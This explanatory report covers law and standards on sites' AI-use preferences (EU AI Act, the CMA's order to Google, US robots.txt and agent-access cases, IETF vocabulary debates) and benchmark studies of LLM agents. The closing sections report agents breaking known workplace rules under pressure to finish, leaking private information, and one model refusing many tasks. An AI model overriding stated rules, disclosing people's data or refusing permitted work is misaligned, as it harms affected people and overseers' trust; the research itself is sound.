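The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, also requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Under Article 53(1)(c), the policy must include a way to find and respect reservations made under Article 4 of the Copyright Directive. W3C's *TDM Reservation Protocol* describes this duty as applying even if the company trained its model outside the EU.

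The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for these companies is more specific. Signatories promise to read and follow robots.txt, as Project DISCO notes. They also promise to comply with other suitable formats, such as those that standards organizations adopt. The forum's operator can't be sure which other formats count. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* mentions several competing ones, including TDMRep and TDM·AI.

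The European Commission wants to reduce the guesswork by listing formats that developers and rights holders generally agree on. It took comments until January 9, 2026, and planned workshops to negotiate the list. SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights* adds that the Commission intends to review the list at least every two years. Once the list exists, a small forum could publish one signal from it and know that the Code's signatories had promised to look for that signal.

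The operator would still have difficulty finding out whether a company kept its promise. According to Cornelißen, Szpunar points to another requirement in the AI Act, that providers of large models publish a summary of their training data. This may help a national newspaper, but a summary of trillions of words is unlikely to mention a forum with 40,000 posts.

None of this applies to the woman who wants to fine-tune a small model at home, because she isn't offering a general-purpose model to anyone. The copyright reservation could still apply to her copying, unless her country's private-copying rules allow it.

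### Answers based on live pages

Most of Szpunar's advice concerns chatbots that retrieve a page and answer from it. The publisher Like Company ran an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Someone later asked Gemini to summarize it, and Gemini described a 25-meter pool that the article did not mention, as Rijo (2026) recounts in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*.

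Press publishers in the EU have a special right over the online use of their publications. Advocate General Szpunar thinks a chatbot can infringe this right in two ways, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). It can get around an effective technical barrier, such as a paywall, or its answer can reproduce the article's form of expression so recognizably that the user no longer needs the original. Repeating the facts does not infringe the right. The chatbot's provider is responsible if copying the expression is inherent in its business or if it has taken no credible steps to prevent such copying.

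Szpunar doubts that the dolphin summary met this test. The right protects how a journalist tells a story, so a chatbot that invents half its answer may be safer from this particular claim than one that paraphrases the article faithfully.

Szpunar also rejects Google's argument that publishers implicitly license chatbots to reuse any article they leave freely accessible. If the Court agrees, AI companies in the EU will find it harder to treat an unblocked page as consent. But that wouldn't by itself give an express refusal legal force. A robots.txt rule doesn't stop anyone from opening a page, so it probably isn't the kind of barrier he has in mind. A newspaper that refuses grounding in robots.txt may therefore gain little under his test unless it also blocks the fetcher.

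The patient forum gains even less, because it isn't a press publication. The directive defines that term as a mainly journalistic collection under someone's editorial control, and the forum is a group of forty patients comparing side effects. A member could still complain under ordinary copyright law if a summary copied her wording.

Thibault Schrepel, a scholar of competition law, objects that the opinion assumes too much about the market. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) counts 34 assumptions about markets, 18 of them unsourced. The central one is that publishers can bargain with Google, and Schrepel notes that no competition authority has found this. The objection is serious because a right to refuse is of little use to a publisher that can't do without Google's visitors.

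### The UK's order to Google

The UK's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), has tried to make it easier for publishers to refuse AI uses of their content. It had already designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which allows it to impose special rules on the company. On June 3, 2026, it required Google to give publishers effective controls over the use of their search content in generative AI (CMA, *Google search publisher conduct requirement*, 2026).

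The controls must cover AI features in search, such as AI Overviews. After consulting publishers and others, the CMA added an opt-out from fine-tuning, according to SCL's *CMA imposes new conduct requirement on Google Search under the DMCC Act*. Google must also credit publishers with clear links in AI-generated results. Fortune (2026) reports that, under the order, a publisher is anyone who puts content on the web that people in Britain can see, so the forum's operator qualifies.

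Google began testing its new control on the day of the order. The control is a setting in Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners, that lets a site decide whether its links and content appear in AI search features. Dawn's *UK allows websites to opt out of Google AI search* reports that sites that opt out get no visitors from those features. Losing those visitors seems acceptable for a newspaper that would rather have readers click on an ordinary result, but opting out is still risky because some people never scroll past the AI answer.

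Controls for individual pages will take longer. PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today* reports that Google told the CMA it would need the nine-month implementation period for them, which suggests they will arrive in March 2027. If a forum member wants her thread kept out of AI Overviews before then, the operator may have to withdraw the whole forum or leave her thread in.

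Unlike most signals, this control has a regulator's backing, but only Google has to respect it. The setting is in Google's own dashboard, not a public file, so Claude and ChatGPT can't read it or infer from it how the operator feels about AI answers in general.

### Pages about people

Copyright and the CMA's order protect whoever publishes a page, while data protection law protects the people the page describes. A site operator can't waive those people's rights by writing `search=y`.

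Under the GDPR, an organization that collects personal data needs a lawful basis, such as the person's consent or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests don't override. A website's permission is not one of these bases. The forum is full of health data, which requires a further justification, such as that the person has "manifestly made public" the information. A member who posts about her illness under her real name has arguably done so, but if she mentions her husband's depression in the same post, he has not made that information public himself.

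The insurer that wants to find claimants who skipped their medication therefore can't cite the operator's permission for search as a defense. It needs its own lawful basis for collecting the posts, and it would have trouble showing that its interest in rejecting claims outweighs the members' interest in talking freely to other patients.

When a company relies on its legitimate interests to process personal data, a refusal can matter more than a permission, because regulators ask what the people concerned could reasonably expect. If a forum told its members that it refuses AI training, a company can hardly argue that they expected their posts to be used for it.

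The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal activities, which probably covers the woman who reads a summary of a thread about her new drug. A model that she trained for herself might also be exempt, but one that she put online for other patients would probably not be. The company that runs her agent can't claim her exemption for copies it keeps for its own purposes. (Some details may change, since the EU governments' text for revising the regulation amends fourteen of its articles, according to the Council of the EU.)

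### Robots.txt in American courts

American copyright law has no equivalent of Article 4's reservation. Whether a company may train on a protected text without permission depends largely on fair use, which courts decide case by case. Ziff Davis, which owns Mashable and other online media, tried another way to give robots.txt legal force.

Ziff Davis accused OpenAI of crawling its sites after the publisher had disallowed GPTBot in robots.txt, and alleged that the bot's activity even rose on some of them. It sued partly under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to circumvent a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a protected work. Encryption on a film disc is the classic example of such a measure.

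In December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's circumvention claim. He reasoned that robots.txt controls access to a website about as well as a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn. A crawler doesn't need a password or a key to open the page and can disregard the file's instructions, which the ruling, quoted in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* on Eric Goldman's blog, calls "merely requests". Stein added that disregarding an instruction isn't circumvention. Ziff Davis then offered more evidence about how the industry treats these files, but Stein (2025), in *Opinion & Order*, refused to revive the claim.

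The decision didn't end the lawsuit. Courthouse News reports that a trademark claim over Mashable survived, for example. The decision also doesn't establish that OpenAI was entitled to copy the articles. But its reasoning makes purpose-limited permissions harder to enforce. A site that puts its pages behind a password has a much better claim under section 1201, but a password can't allow search while blocking training.

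Contracts often limit what people may do with something they receive, but they require agreement, and American courts generally look for notice of the terms and some sign of assent. Downloading robots.txt and continuing to crawl is not clear evidence of either, particularly if the file contains only requests. Terms of service that a person accepts when she opens an account are much stronger. The forum could ask new members to agree not to train models on other people's posts, but anyone can read its threads without joining.

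### Amazon and the shopping agent

Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity tests whether a site can use computer-access law to bar an agent sent by a customer. Amazon sued in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose assistant can shop on Amazon from a customer's account. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

An older case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), seemed to favor Amazon. According to Mondaq, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Facebook could shut out a company whose users had willingly shared their passwords with it. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon accounts while the case went on. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that Chesney found the customer's permission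 insufficient because Amazon had refused to give its own.

The Ninth Circuit reversed that result on August 4. The court wrote that it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", as quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

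Of these cases, this ruling comes closest to endorsing the view that an agent is its user's tool. But the judges considered two statutes, on the evidence so far, and decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on them. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, therefore goes too far in writing that sites now face agent traffic that no statute lets them bar. The ruling also doesn't require Amazon to serve Comet, so Amazon can still try to block the browser technically.

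The result may also depend on where the agent runs. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's description of Comet, which takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on where to go next. Google-Agent runs on Google's servers, so a site could argue that Google, not the user, is accessing the site.

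If an agent's visit to a site counts as the user's, the agent's violations of the site's rules may count as hers too. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* suggests that companies may now rely more on their terms of service to control agents. A shopper who accepted those terms years ago, probably without reading them, could then lose her account because of something her agent did, even though the agent could have read the terms quickly.

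The hacking law would do little to enforce limits on purpose even if Amazon had won. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to look up a license plate in a database he was entitled to use. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, despite his improper motive. By the same reasoning, a company that is allowed to open a forum thread doesn't violate the hacking law by training a model on it.

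### Where the law leaves the choice open

Little of this law concerns an agent reading for one person. Suppose the forum adds a refusal of AI Use, and the woman's agent summarizes the thread anyway. In the United States, Stein's reasoning would defeat a claim that the agent had circumvented an access control, and the Ninth Circuit might treat her as the visitor. In the UK, the CMA's order applies only to Google's services. In the EU, Article 4 could matter if the agent's provider copies the thread to analyze it, but no court has yet decided how a reservation affects a single summary that a user requested. If the agent reports the facts in its own words, the members would have a weak copyright claim.

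Her request for a custom model depends much more on where she lives. In Germany, the forum's refusal may remove an exception that she needs, while in California it would at most be one fact in a fair use argument. Her agent may not know which law applies, since she could be in Hamburg, the forum's server in London and the agent's provider in San Francisco.

The law also gives her agent little guidance on conduct unrelated to copying. The forum's terms may forbid the agent to post under her name, for example, but the signals don't cover posting. California gave legal backing to Global Privacy Control, but no legislature has done the same for a site's preferences about an agent's everyday reading and posting, so the agent's developer mostly has to decide which of those preferences to respect.

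## How to tell what purpose an action serves

A developer who wants an agent to respect a refusal of AI training has to know which actions serve training. The IETF's AI Preferences group expected to settle the definitions in 2025. In June it reported that its vocabulary was nearly finished, but when it held a last call for remaining objections in September, several participants objected to the whole approach.

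### The objection that AI is a technique

The main objection, which the IETF explained in *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), is that AI is "a technique, not a purpose". On this view, a preference about AI is like a preference about Python. A programmer could use Python to sort the patient forum's threads by date or to help an insurer find claimants who skipped their medication. The forum's members would care much more about which of these the programmer was doing than about the use of Python.

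The draft then had four categories: Automated Processing, which was the broadest, and within it AI Training, Generative AI Training and Search. In a message that Nottingham (2025) quoted on the group's mailing list, Eric Rescorla described a system that would escape the training categories. Its operator collects as many pages as AI companies now use for training, but trains the model on only a few of them. The model looks up the others as needed to answer questions. In both cases the company uses a site's content to generate new content, but the draft counted this use as training only if it changed the model's parameters.

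Rescorla wanted categories based on what a company uses a page for. They ranged from indexing, which helps people find the page, to substitution, which gives them something to use instead. Summaries fall in between. So does a short program that a model writes after learning from many others, since it may not reduce demand for any of them. Rescorla conceded that these uses would probably be harder to define, but saw little value in precise definitions that didn't fit the problem.

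Chris Needham objected on the BBC's behalf that the draft had no category for grounding. Needham (2025) feared that an AI-written answer with links could count as Search. Publishers need to appear in search results, so they would then have to allow this use even if they objected to it.

One advantage of categories based on technique is that a company can check them. Its engineers can find out whether a training run used the forum's threads. But whether a summary substitutes for a thread depends on the reader, because some patients will stop at the summary and others will follow the link and join the forum.

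### The rise and fall of "AI output"

The group met in Zürich in October 2025 to try again. Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* (2026) describes a proposal to define categories by what a system shows its users. A new category, AI Output, would cover any use of a page to produce an AI system's output. Search would be a narrower case, in which the output links to the page and quotes it word for word.

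A search company then confirmed that permission to appear in search results would be little use without permission to train. Search engines train models on the pages in their index to rank them well. The group let each output category include whatever training its outputs required, and added a separate category for producing foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Participants couldn't agree on what "search" meant, so they called the search category "Lederhosen" during the meeting.

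The AI Output category appealed to site owners because they can see what a chatbot produces but not how it works. Within weeks, however, participants disagreed about output that goes to other software, according to the IETF's *Session Summary* (2025), an AI-generated account of the November meetings. If the category covers only what people see, a company could pass the forum's threads to another company's agent without using them for AI Output. Including output to software may extend the category to exchanges between programs inside a single product. Nobody could say where the duty to respect a preference ended once an agent had passed the content on.

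The group said it was "back to square one", planned to remove AI Output from the draft, and set a new deadline of August 2026, which it also missed. In March 2026, the chairs recalled that the category had seemed promising in Zürich but had drawn criticism since, according to IETF minutes (2026).

The proposed definition of training also changed more than once. At a meeting in March, one participant suggested defining it by whether a model's weights, its learned parameters, were changing. In April, the group preferred a definition covering all AI models and agreed not to mention weights or parameters. EDRLab, a digital publishing organization that took part, believed the group had reached a consensus on this. But the September draft by Keller and Thomson covers only generative models and defines training by changes to their learned parameters.

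Two of the three current categories, AI Training and AI Use, therefore still describe a technique, and only Search describes a purpose. A site that refuses both AI Training and AI Use closes the gap Rescorla found. The forum refuses only training, so a company could keep all 40,000 posts in a database for its chatbot to retrieve from and still comply.

### When one use turns into another

Purpose-based categories have their own difficulty, which is that the purpose may become clear only long after a company has fetched the page.

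Search is the most common example. As a participant says in the IETF's *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting* (2026), "currently there is no non-AI search". If Google trained a model on the forum members' posts, that wouldn't by itself show that it had ignored the operator's refusal, because the operator allowed search, and that permission includes training a model that only ranks results. To show a violation, somebody would have to find that Google also used the model for something else.

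The drug-safety agency could break the forum's refusal without training anything new. Suppose it adapts a language model on the forum's posts to flag unreported side effects, a use the refusal doesn't cover, and six months later lets the same model write replies to patients. The model now counts as generative under the draft, so its earlier training on the posts seems to become AI Training after the fact. Participants in April worried about this kind of switch, which is partly why many preferred the broader definition.

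Text retrieved for an answer can also end up in training. At the same meeting, the IETF group agreed that a refusal of training applies to systems that feed users' interactions back into training. Suppose the woman with the new prescription asks for a summary of a thread and marks it as helpful. If her assistant's developer later trains on conversations that users liked, the model learns from the members' stories, even though no training crawler visited the forum. A developer that wants to respect the forum's refusal must therefore keep it attached to the conversation as well as to the page.

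Companies can also tie purposes together. EDRLab reports that the dominant search engines say they would drop a site from their index if it allowed search but refused AI answers, because both draw on the same data. This may not be technically necessary, since Microsoft already lets sites refuse grounding without affecting their ordinary Bing rankings.

### Purpose as part of a plan

The IETF group never defined what it means for an action to serve a purpose. Tschantz, Datta and Wing had proposed a definition in 2012, for privacy laws such as HIPAA, in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*. Earlier software for enforcing such rules relied on somebody to label each action with its purpose, and they wanted to establish what makes a label correct. Under their definition, an action is for a purpose if the person doing it chose it as part of a plan to achieve that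 purpose as well as possible.

They tested this definition against a simpler one, that an action is for a purpose if it actually helps achieve that purpose. In a survey, 187 people read about a hospital whose policy allowed staff to share records with outside specialists only for treatment. When a case worker shared a record as part of a plan to treat the patient and the treatment failed, 95% said the case worker had obeyed the policy. When the plan was to save the hospital money and the treatment happened to succeed, 71% said the case worker had not obeyed it. The researchers acknowledge that mentioning plans explicitly in the stories may have led people toward their definition.

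To make the definition precise, they model the situation as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe choices made one after another under uncertainty. It has five parts:

- the states the situation can be in, such as "no thread fetched yet"
- the actions available, such as fetching a thread
- the probability that an action in one state leads to each other state
- a reward, which is a number for how well an action in a given state serves the purpose
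- a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

The process is called "Markov" because what happens next depends only on the present state and action. A plan specifies an action for every state, and its value is the average total reward it earns:

```
value = average of ( r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … )
```

Here r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ for the second, and so on. A plan is best for a purpose if it has the highest value when the rewards measure only that purpose. Tschantz and colleagues add that the plan must not contain redundant actions, meaning ones that could be removed without lowering that value.

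The main example is a physician who takes an X-ray at a hospital and sends it to his own private practice for a special test. In nine cases out of ten, the X-ray alone is enough for a diagnosis. A diagnosis is worth 12, discounted by a factor of γ for each step it takes. If he sends the X-ray when it is already enough, the extra step reduces the value from 12γ to 12γ². No optimal treatment plan includes that delay, so an auditor who finds it in the records has found a violation.

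In the tenth case the physician needs the special test, and sending the X-ray is the right choice for treatment even if the test then fails. But his practice also earns money from it. The best plan for treating the patient and a best plan for making a profit contain the same actions, so the auditor can't tell which plan he was following. Tschantz and colleagues call this "tenable deniability".

### One fetch and 400 fetches

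The same method works for the forum. Suppose the woman's agent wants to answer a question about her drug, a correct answer is worth 10, and each fetch costs 1. If one thread contains the answer, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, then:

```
1 fetch:       10 − 1    =     9
400 fetches:   10 − 400  =  −390
```

An agent that planned only to answer her question would stop after one fetch. If an agent fetched 400 threads, it or whoever controls it must have had another purpose.

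With a discount factor below 1, unnecessary fetches are ruled out even if the invented cost is set to zero, which is close to what a large company pays for a fetch. Those made before the answer delay it, like the physician's unnecessary test, and those made afterwards are redundant.

An honest agent may still need several fetches, because it doesn't know in advance which thread has the answer. If each thread has a one-in-four chance of containing it, the expected benefit of another fetch is 2.5 times its burden, so the agent should keep looking. It will need four fetches on average, and more than twelve about 3% of the time. A dozen fetches are therefore weak evidence of a hidden purpose.

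The right number also depends on the question. If she asks how many members taking her drug report dizziness, the agent may have to read all 300 threads that mention it. If a complete count is worth 500 to her, the net value of this plan is 200. The forum's server never receives her question, so the operator can't tell a large count from the start of a bulk copy, though the company that runs the agent usually could.

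It is even harder to judge a search engine's purpose by the number of fetches, because a search engine and a company that wants training data would both do best to fetch every public thread on the forum. Many sites want to allow search and refuse training, but fetch counts are least useful for telling those two purposes apart.

An auditor applying a strict test could also accuse an operator whose software is just badly written. The auditor might decide that most of the requests xAI's fetcher sends for each question are redundant, but careless engineering explains them at least as well as a secret plan does. Tschantz and colleagues accept that their model requires better planning than people are capable of.

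### What the forum's log leaves out

Now suppose the agent fetches only one thread, and a page is worth 2 to a company collecting training data. The fetch costs 1, so it is worthwhile for training as well as for answering. Either of these sequences could have happened:

```
fetch → answer → stop
fetch → answer → keep a copy → train
```

The forum's log contains the same single request in both cases. Someone who could see the whole second sequence would know that answering the woman wasn't the only purpose, because keeping the copy and training on it add nothing to her answer. The forum doesn't have the records it would need to tell the cases apart using the definition.

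Small fetches, each made to answer a genuine question, can also add up to a copy of the whole forum. If 20 posts fit on a page, the forum has 2,000 pages. If 500 people a day each ask an assistant a question that needs a different page, the assistant's developer could collect the whole forum in four days. More realistically, it would take some months, since many people will ask about the same threads.

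Tschantz and colleagues consider it "practically impossible" to prove that somebody acted only for an allowed purpose. This doesn't worry them much, because a person whose actions all fit that purpose is at least doing the right things, perhaps for the wrong reasons. That is fair in the physician's case, since the patient needed the test, but it's less reassuring for the forum, whose members are worried about what happens after the fetch. *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2013) extended the method from actions to uses of information, which is closer to what a refusal of training restricts.

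### Crawlers, deletion, records and audits

Companies that use separate crawlers for search and training could also keep the pages from each crawler in separate stores. An engineer who copied pages from the search store into a training set would then be breaking a clear internal rule. However, separate crawlers make sites serve the same pages twice. During the last call, Rescorla asked what a crawler with several purposes should do when a site allows only some of them, and guessed that it might have to stay away unless the site allowed all of them. A company could instead fetch each page once and limit what each of its systems does with the copy.

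Programmers can enforce such limits inside a company with a method by Hayati and Abadi, which Tschantz and colleagues describe. They label each piece of data with the purposes it may be used for, and each part of the program with the purpose it serves. If data labeled "search" could reach code labeled "training", the program won't compile. This would catch an honest mistake, but somebody still has to label the code correctly. A team that trains a ranking model would label its work "search", and the model would need the same label to stop another team from putting it into a chatbot.

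Deleting pages quickly may be the most useful measure for assistants. Suppose an assistant's system deletes each page after an hour, and no training run can access it before then. Fetching the page then takes effort and contributes nothing to training. A plan aimed at training wouldn't include the fetch, so an auditor could conclude that the fetch had another purpose. The forum's refusal is easier to check this way than the hospital's policy, because it forbids one purpose instead of allowing only one. But the company also has to limit its use of the conversation, since a summary of the thread may remain there after the page is deleted.

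Records of use would help with pages that a company has good reason to keep, such as those in a search index. For each page, the company could record which systems read it, which models it trained on the page and where those models went. An auditor could then look for steps that the permitted purpose doesn't explain. The auditor would also need a model of what the company could have done instead, which is a lot of work. Tschantz and colleagues needed up to 70 minutes on a laptop to check one such model with 16,250 states, and a real AI company is far more complicated.

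One simpler check, used in an older system, compares each request for data with earlier requests made for the same stated purpose and flags those that look unusual. A forum could do this with agents that say they are reading for one person. The check would miss careful cheats and flag some people with unusual questions, so it is better for deciding whom to investigate than who is guilty.

The IETF group won't provide audits. Its charter excludes technical enforcement and measures for auditing AI training, according to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref) Internet Drafts*. When participants asked in November 2025 how to test whether a system was following a preference, an editor said the system's operator should be able to determine this internally. An internal check helps companies that want to comply, but it doesn't let the forum verify that they do. A regulator or a contract would have to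 give an outsider access to the records.

### What an agent knows about its operator

If an action's purpose is set by whoever planned it, one fetch can serve two purposes. The woman's agent fetches a thread because it plans to answer her question. The company that runs the agent may have designed the system partly to collect training data. The agent could truthfully tell the forum that it is fetching the thread for one answer, and the company could still train on the thread later.

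An agent can know its instructions, its tools and whatever its operator has published. It usually can't see whether a tool keeps a copy of the page or what happens to the conversation after it ends. Its information about its operator's policies may also be out of date. For example, a model trained before December 2025 might answer that ChatGPT-User obeys robots.txt, because OpenAI documented this at the time.

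Operators could tell their agents what happens to the pages they fetch. A fetching tool could return each page with a note such as "deleted after one hour, never used for training", which the agent could pass on to a site that asked. The agent would have to take its operator's word for it, but the note would be a specific promise that an auditor could check. If the agent hands the thread to another company's agent, the note covers only the first company. In November 2026, a participant asked on the IETF group's mailing list who is bound by a reading of robots.txt, and for how long.

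An agent often knows more about its user's purpose, because she has to tell it what she wants. If she asks for every post so that she can fine-tune a model, the agent knows why she wants them. But she could also ask for 20 pages a day without giving a reason, and in 100 days she would have the whole forum. An agent with no memory of earlier sessions would take her for a patient who reads a lot, while one that remembered them might notice that she never asked a question about most of the pages.

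## Whether language models can judge what a context allows

The patient forum's file has no rule for many things an agent might do there, such as summarizing a thread, and it does not distinguish an insurer's search from a patient's. In such cases, an agent can respect the members' terms only by inferring them from context. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether language models can do this, mostly with scenarios that draw on Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity.

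### Answering questions about norms

An early test, ConfAIde, from *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* (2023), has four tiers of increasing difficulty. In the first, a model estimates, without context, how sensitive people would find ten kinds of information, such as their messages or health status. Later tiers add context, and the hardest require the model to work out what different people know or think. According to *Privacy Conductor* (2026), the models often revealed information that the context forbade them to share.

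PrivacyLens (2024) also tests what models do. Its 493 scenarios are based on norms from privacy laws, the research literature and surveys of the public. PrivacyLens turns each norm into a short story, then turns the story into a record of an agent's work so far. The model has to take the final step, such as sending an email. It fails if it shares information that is inappropriate for that recipient (*Privacy Collapse*, 2026).

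*IDP-Bench* (2026) reports that models often acted differently from how they answered direct questions, and that leading models leaked private information in more than 25% of interactions. For example, a model might correctly answer that an employer shouldn't learn a patient's diagnosis, then mention it in an email to the employer explaining her absence. A direct question draws the model's attention to the privacy problem, which it has to notice unprompted when writing the email.

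### Agents at work in a user's apps

Newer tests give agents more information to sort through. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents on 117 scenarios in a workspace with six apps, including a calendar, messages and a to-do list. Each scenario lists what the agent's output must include and what it must leave out.

| Agent | Included what it should | Leaked something | Refused |
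|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 13.7% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 18.8% | 41.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 78.6% | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.6% | 98.3% | 0.0% |

These rates overstate how often agents would leak in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for scenarios that made other models leak and kept those. The differences between agents are more informative. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both completed most tasks, but one leaked in 14% of scenarios and the other in 98%. GPT-5.4 leaked little, partly because it refused so often.

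Two Claude models also had to operate the apps themselves instead of reading the apps' contents as text. Opus 4.7 leaked private information in 6 of the 14 runs in which it produced something, and Sonnet 4.6 in 8 of 10. In one run, Nora wanted a status update, and the user asked Opus to check a to-do list and message her what remained. Opus sent her all twelve items, including four that should have stayed private: a plumber, a vet, a dry cleaner and an outside business contact. Whether this was a mistake is debatable, because the user asked for the remaining items, but a human assistant would probably have guessed that Nora didn't need to know about items such as the vet.

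Leaks can also accumulate over repeated use. Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) quotes the results of CIMemories, a test of models that remember facts about their users. GPT-5's violation rate rose from 0.1% with one task to 9.6% with 40, and to 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompt five times. The models leaked different facts in response to identical prompts. When prompts urged the models to protect privacy, they tended to share everything or nothing.

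### Prompts, checks and reinforcement learning

More specific prompts work better. Goel and Gurevych told three agents to list the recipient and the norms for that recipient before writing anything. Among runs in which the agents attempted the task, leaks fell from 51.7% to 16.2% on average. The agents also included the required information in 86.3% of scenarios, up from 63.2%. A separate model that edited the finished messages did much worse. It wasn't given the task, so it deleted necessary information too.

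Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* describes a similar method, PrivacyChecker. Before an agent acts, the model identifies the sender, recipient, subject, information type and transmission principle of each flow of information, then decides whether to allow it. When OpenAI's o3 worked with two tools, its leak rate fell with PrivacyChecker from 17.4% to 7.3% in the written PrivacyLens scenarios and from 24.3% to 6.7% in a live version. The method helped less when the agent had three tools, with about one in six live runs still leaking.

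Training can build some of this judgment into a model. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) prompted models to reason about which facts a task required and which to withhold. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a score for each response. A model scored well if it completed the task with appropriate information and lost points if it disclosed anything else.

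Lan and colleagues trained models on only about 700 artificial examples, and the improvement carried over to PrivacyLens. Qwen2.5-14B's leak rate fell from 52.9% to 33.9%, while its helpfulness barely changed, from 2.37 to 2.30 on a scale up to 3. For Mistral-7B, prompting alone reduced leaks slightly more than training did, but helpfulness fell from 1.78 to 1.17, compared with 1.84 after training. Llama-3.1-8B, which leaked least before training, didn't improve.

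These models are small, and most still leaked in about a third of cases after training. The improvement may also be fragile, since *Privacy Collapse* found that harmless fine-tuning can make a model stop following contextual norms. A developer who fine-tunes a model that follows these norms, for example to adapt it for customer service, would need to test it again.

### The criticism that these tests misuse the theory

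Shvartzshnaider and Duddu argue in *Position* (2025) that this research borrows Nissenbaum's vocabulary without applying her theory. They checked nine works, including ConfAIde and PrivacyLens, against four of the theory's commitments. Most of the works used all five of its parameters, but only one treated privacy as appropriate flow rather than secrecy. None defined appropriate flows as those that conform to norms, or held that norms themselves need ethical assessment.

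The second failure matters most for interpreting the scores. PrivacyLens treats laws and survey answers as norms, but a law can permit what a norm forbids. For example, photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate their privacy. Surveys record preferences, and people may dislike a rule that serves the purpose of its context, such as doctors' duty to report certain diseases. Later work hasn't settled this problem. *PrivaCI-Bench* (2025), for instance, takes its norms from legal regulations.

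Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also object that the studies didn't check whether rewording a question or reordering the possible answers changed the result, even though models are sensitive to both. But they don't consider the earlier studies obsolete, and some of the results hold up well.

Scores that depend on the researchers' choice of norm are less reliable. A 14% leak rate means that an agent's actions conflicted with the test's labels in 14% of scenarios, and Nora's message shows how debatable a label can be. Tests of whether a model is consistent are much more reliable. If a model answers that a diagnosis should stay private and then sends it to an employer, either the answer or the action is a mistake, whatever the right norm is. A model that discloses different facts each time it gets the same prompt has also made a mistake.

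None of the nine works tested Nissenbaum's second step, in which somebody decides whether breaking a norm is justified. The drug-safety agency that wants to train on the forum's threads despite a refusal would need that judgment. The tests also mostly concern an agent that passes on its own user's information. On the forum, the agent takes in strangers' stories, and a model that protects its user's information well may be less careful with theirs.

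### Policies in the workplace

Another group of tests gives agents written rules, so the researchers don't have to decide what the norm is. Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, attached 3,057 policies to 375 tasks in business websites. They report two rates:

```
completion rate          =  completed tasks / all tasks
completion under policy  =  completed tasks with no violation / all tasks
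```

Three open-source agents completed an average of 24.3% of tasks, and 15.0% without violating a policy, so about 38% of the tasks they completed involved a violation. The rate of completion without a violation was 18.2% for tasks with one policy and 7.1% for tasks with five or more. Those agents are now old, so the study's design is more useful than its numbers.

Levy and colleagues rank the organization's policies first, the user's preferences second, and the task third. If a company requires new code repositories to be private, the agent must keep one private even if the user asks for a public one. A website's preference isn't in this ranking, because the website is neither the agent's employer nor its user. A good score would therefore show that an agent obeys its own organization, but not that it respects an outside website's file.

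*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) provides about 60,000 items for testing whether software can detect policy violations in records of what web agents did. It also examines whether the first part of a record is enough to predict a violation, which would let a developer stop the agent before it violates the policy.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) is the workplace test closest to the forum's situation. It tested 12 open models on office tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a rule. In one task, a payment needed two signatures and had only one. Sometimes the user stated the rule, and sometimes the agent had to find it in an internal document. In half of these runs, the software also pressed the agent to keep going until it finished. The table shows the average share of runs in which the models broke the rule.

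| | Rule from the user | Rule in a document |
|---|---|---|
| No pressure to finish | 4.7% | 32.2% |
| Pressure to finish | 8.5% | 43.6% |

The agents rarely overlooked the rule. In 87 of 98 sampled violations of document rules under pressure, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before breaking it. In the violations examined, agents most often cited the user's goal as their justification.

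Robots.txt is also a rule that an agent finds in its surroundings, usually one the user hasn't mentioned, so these results suggest that some agents would read the forum's refusal, describe it accurately and proceed anyway. But the models differed widely. Under pressure, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of the document rules and gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%.

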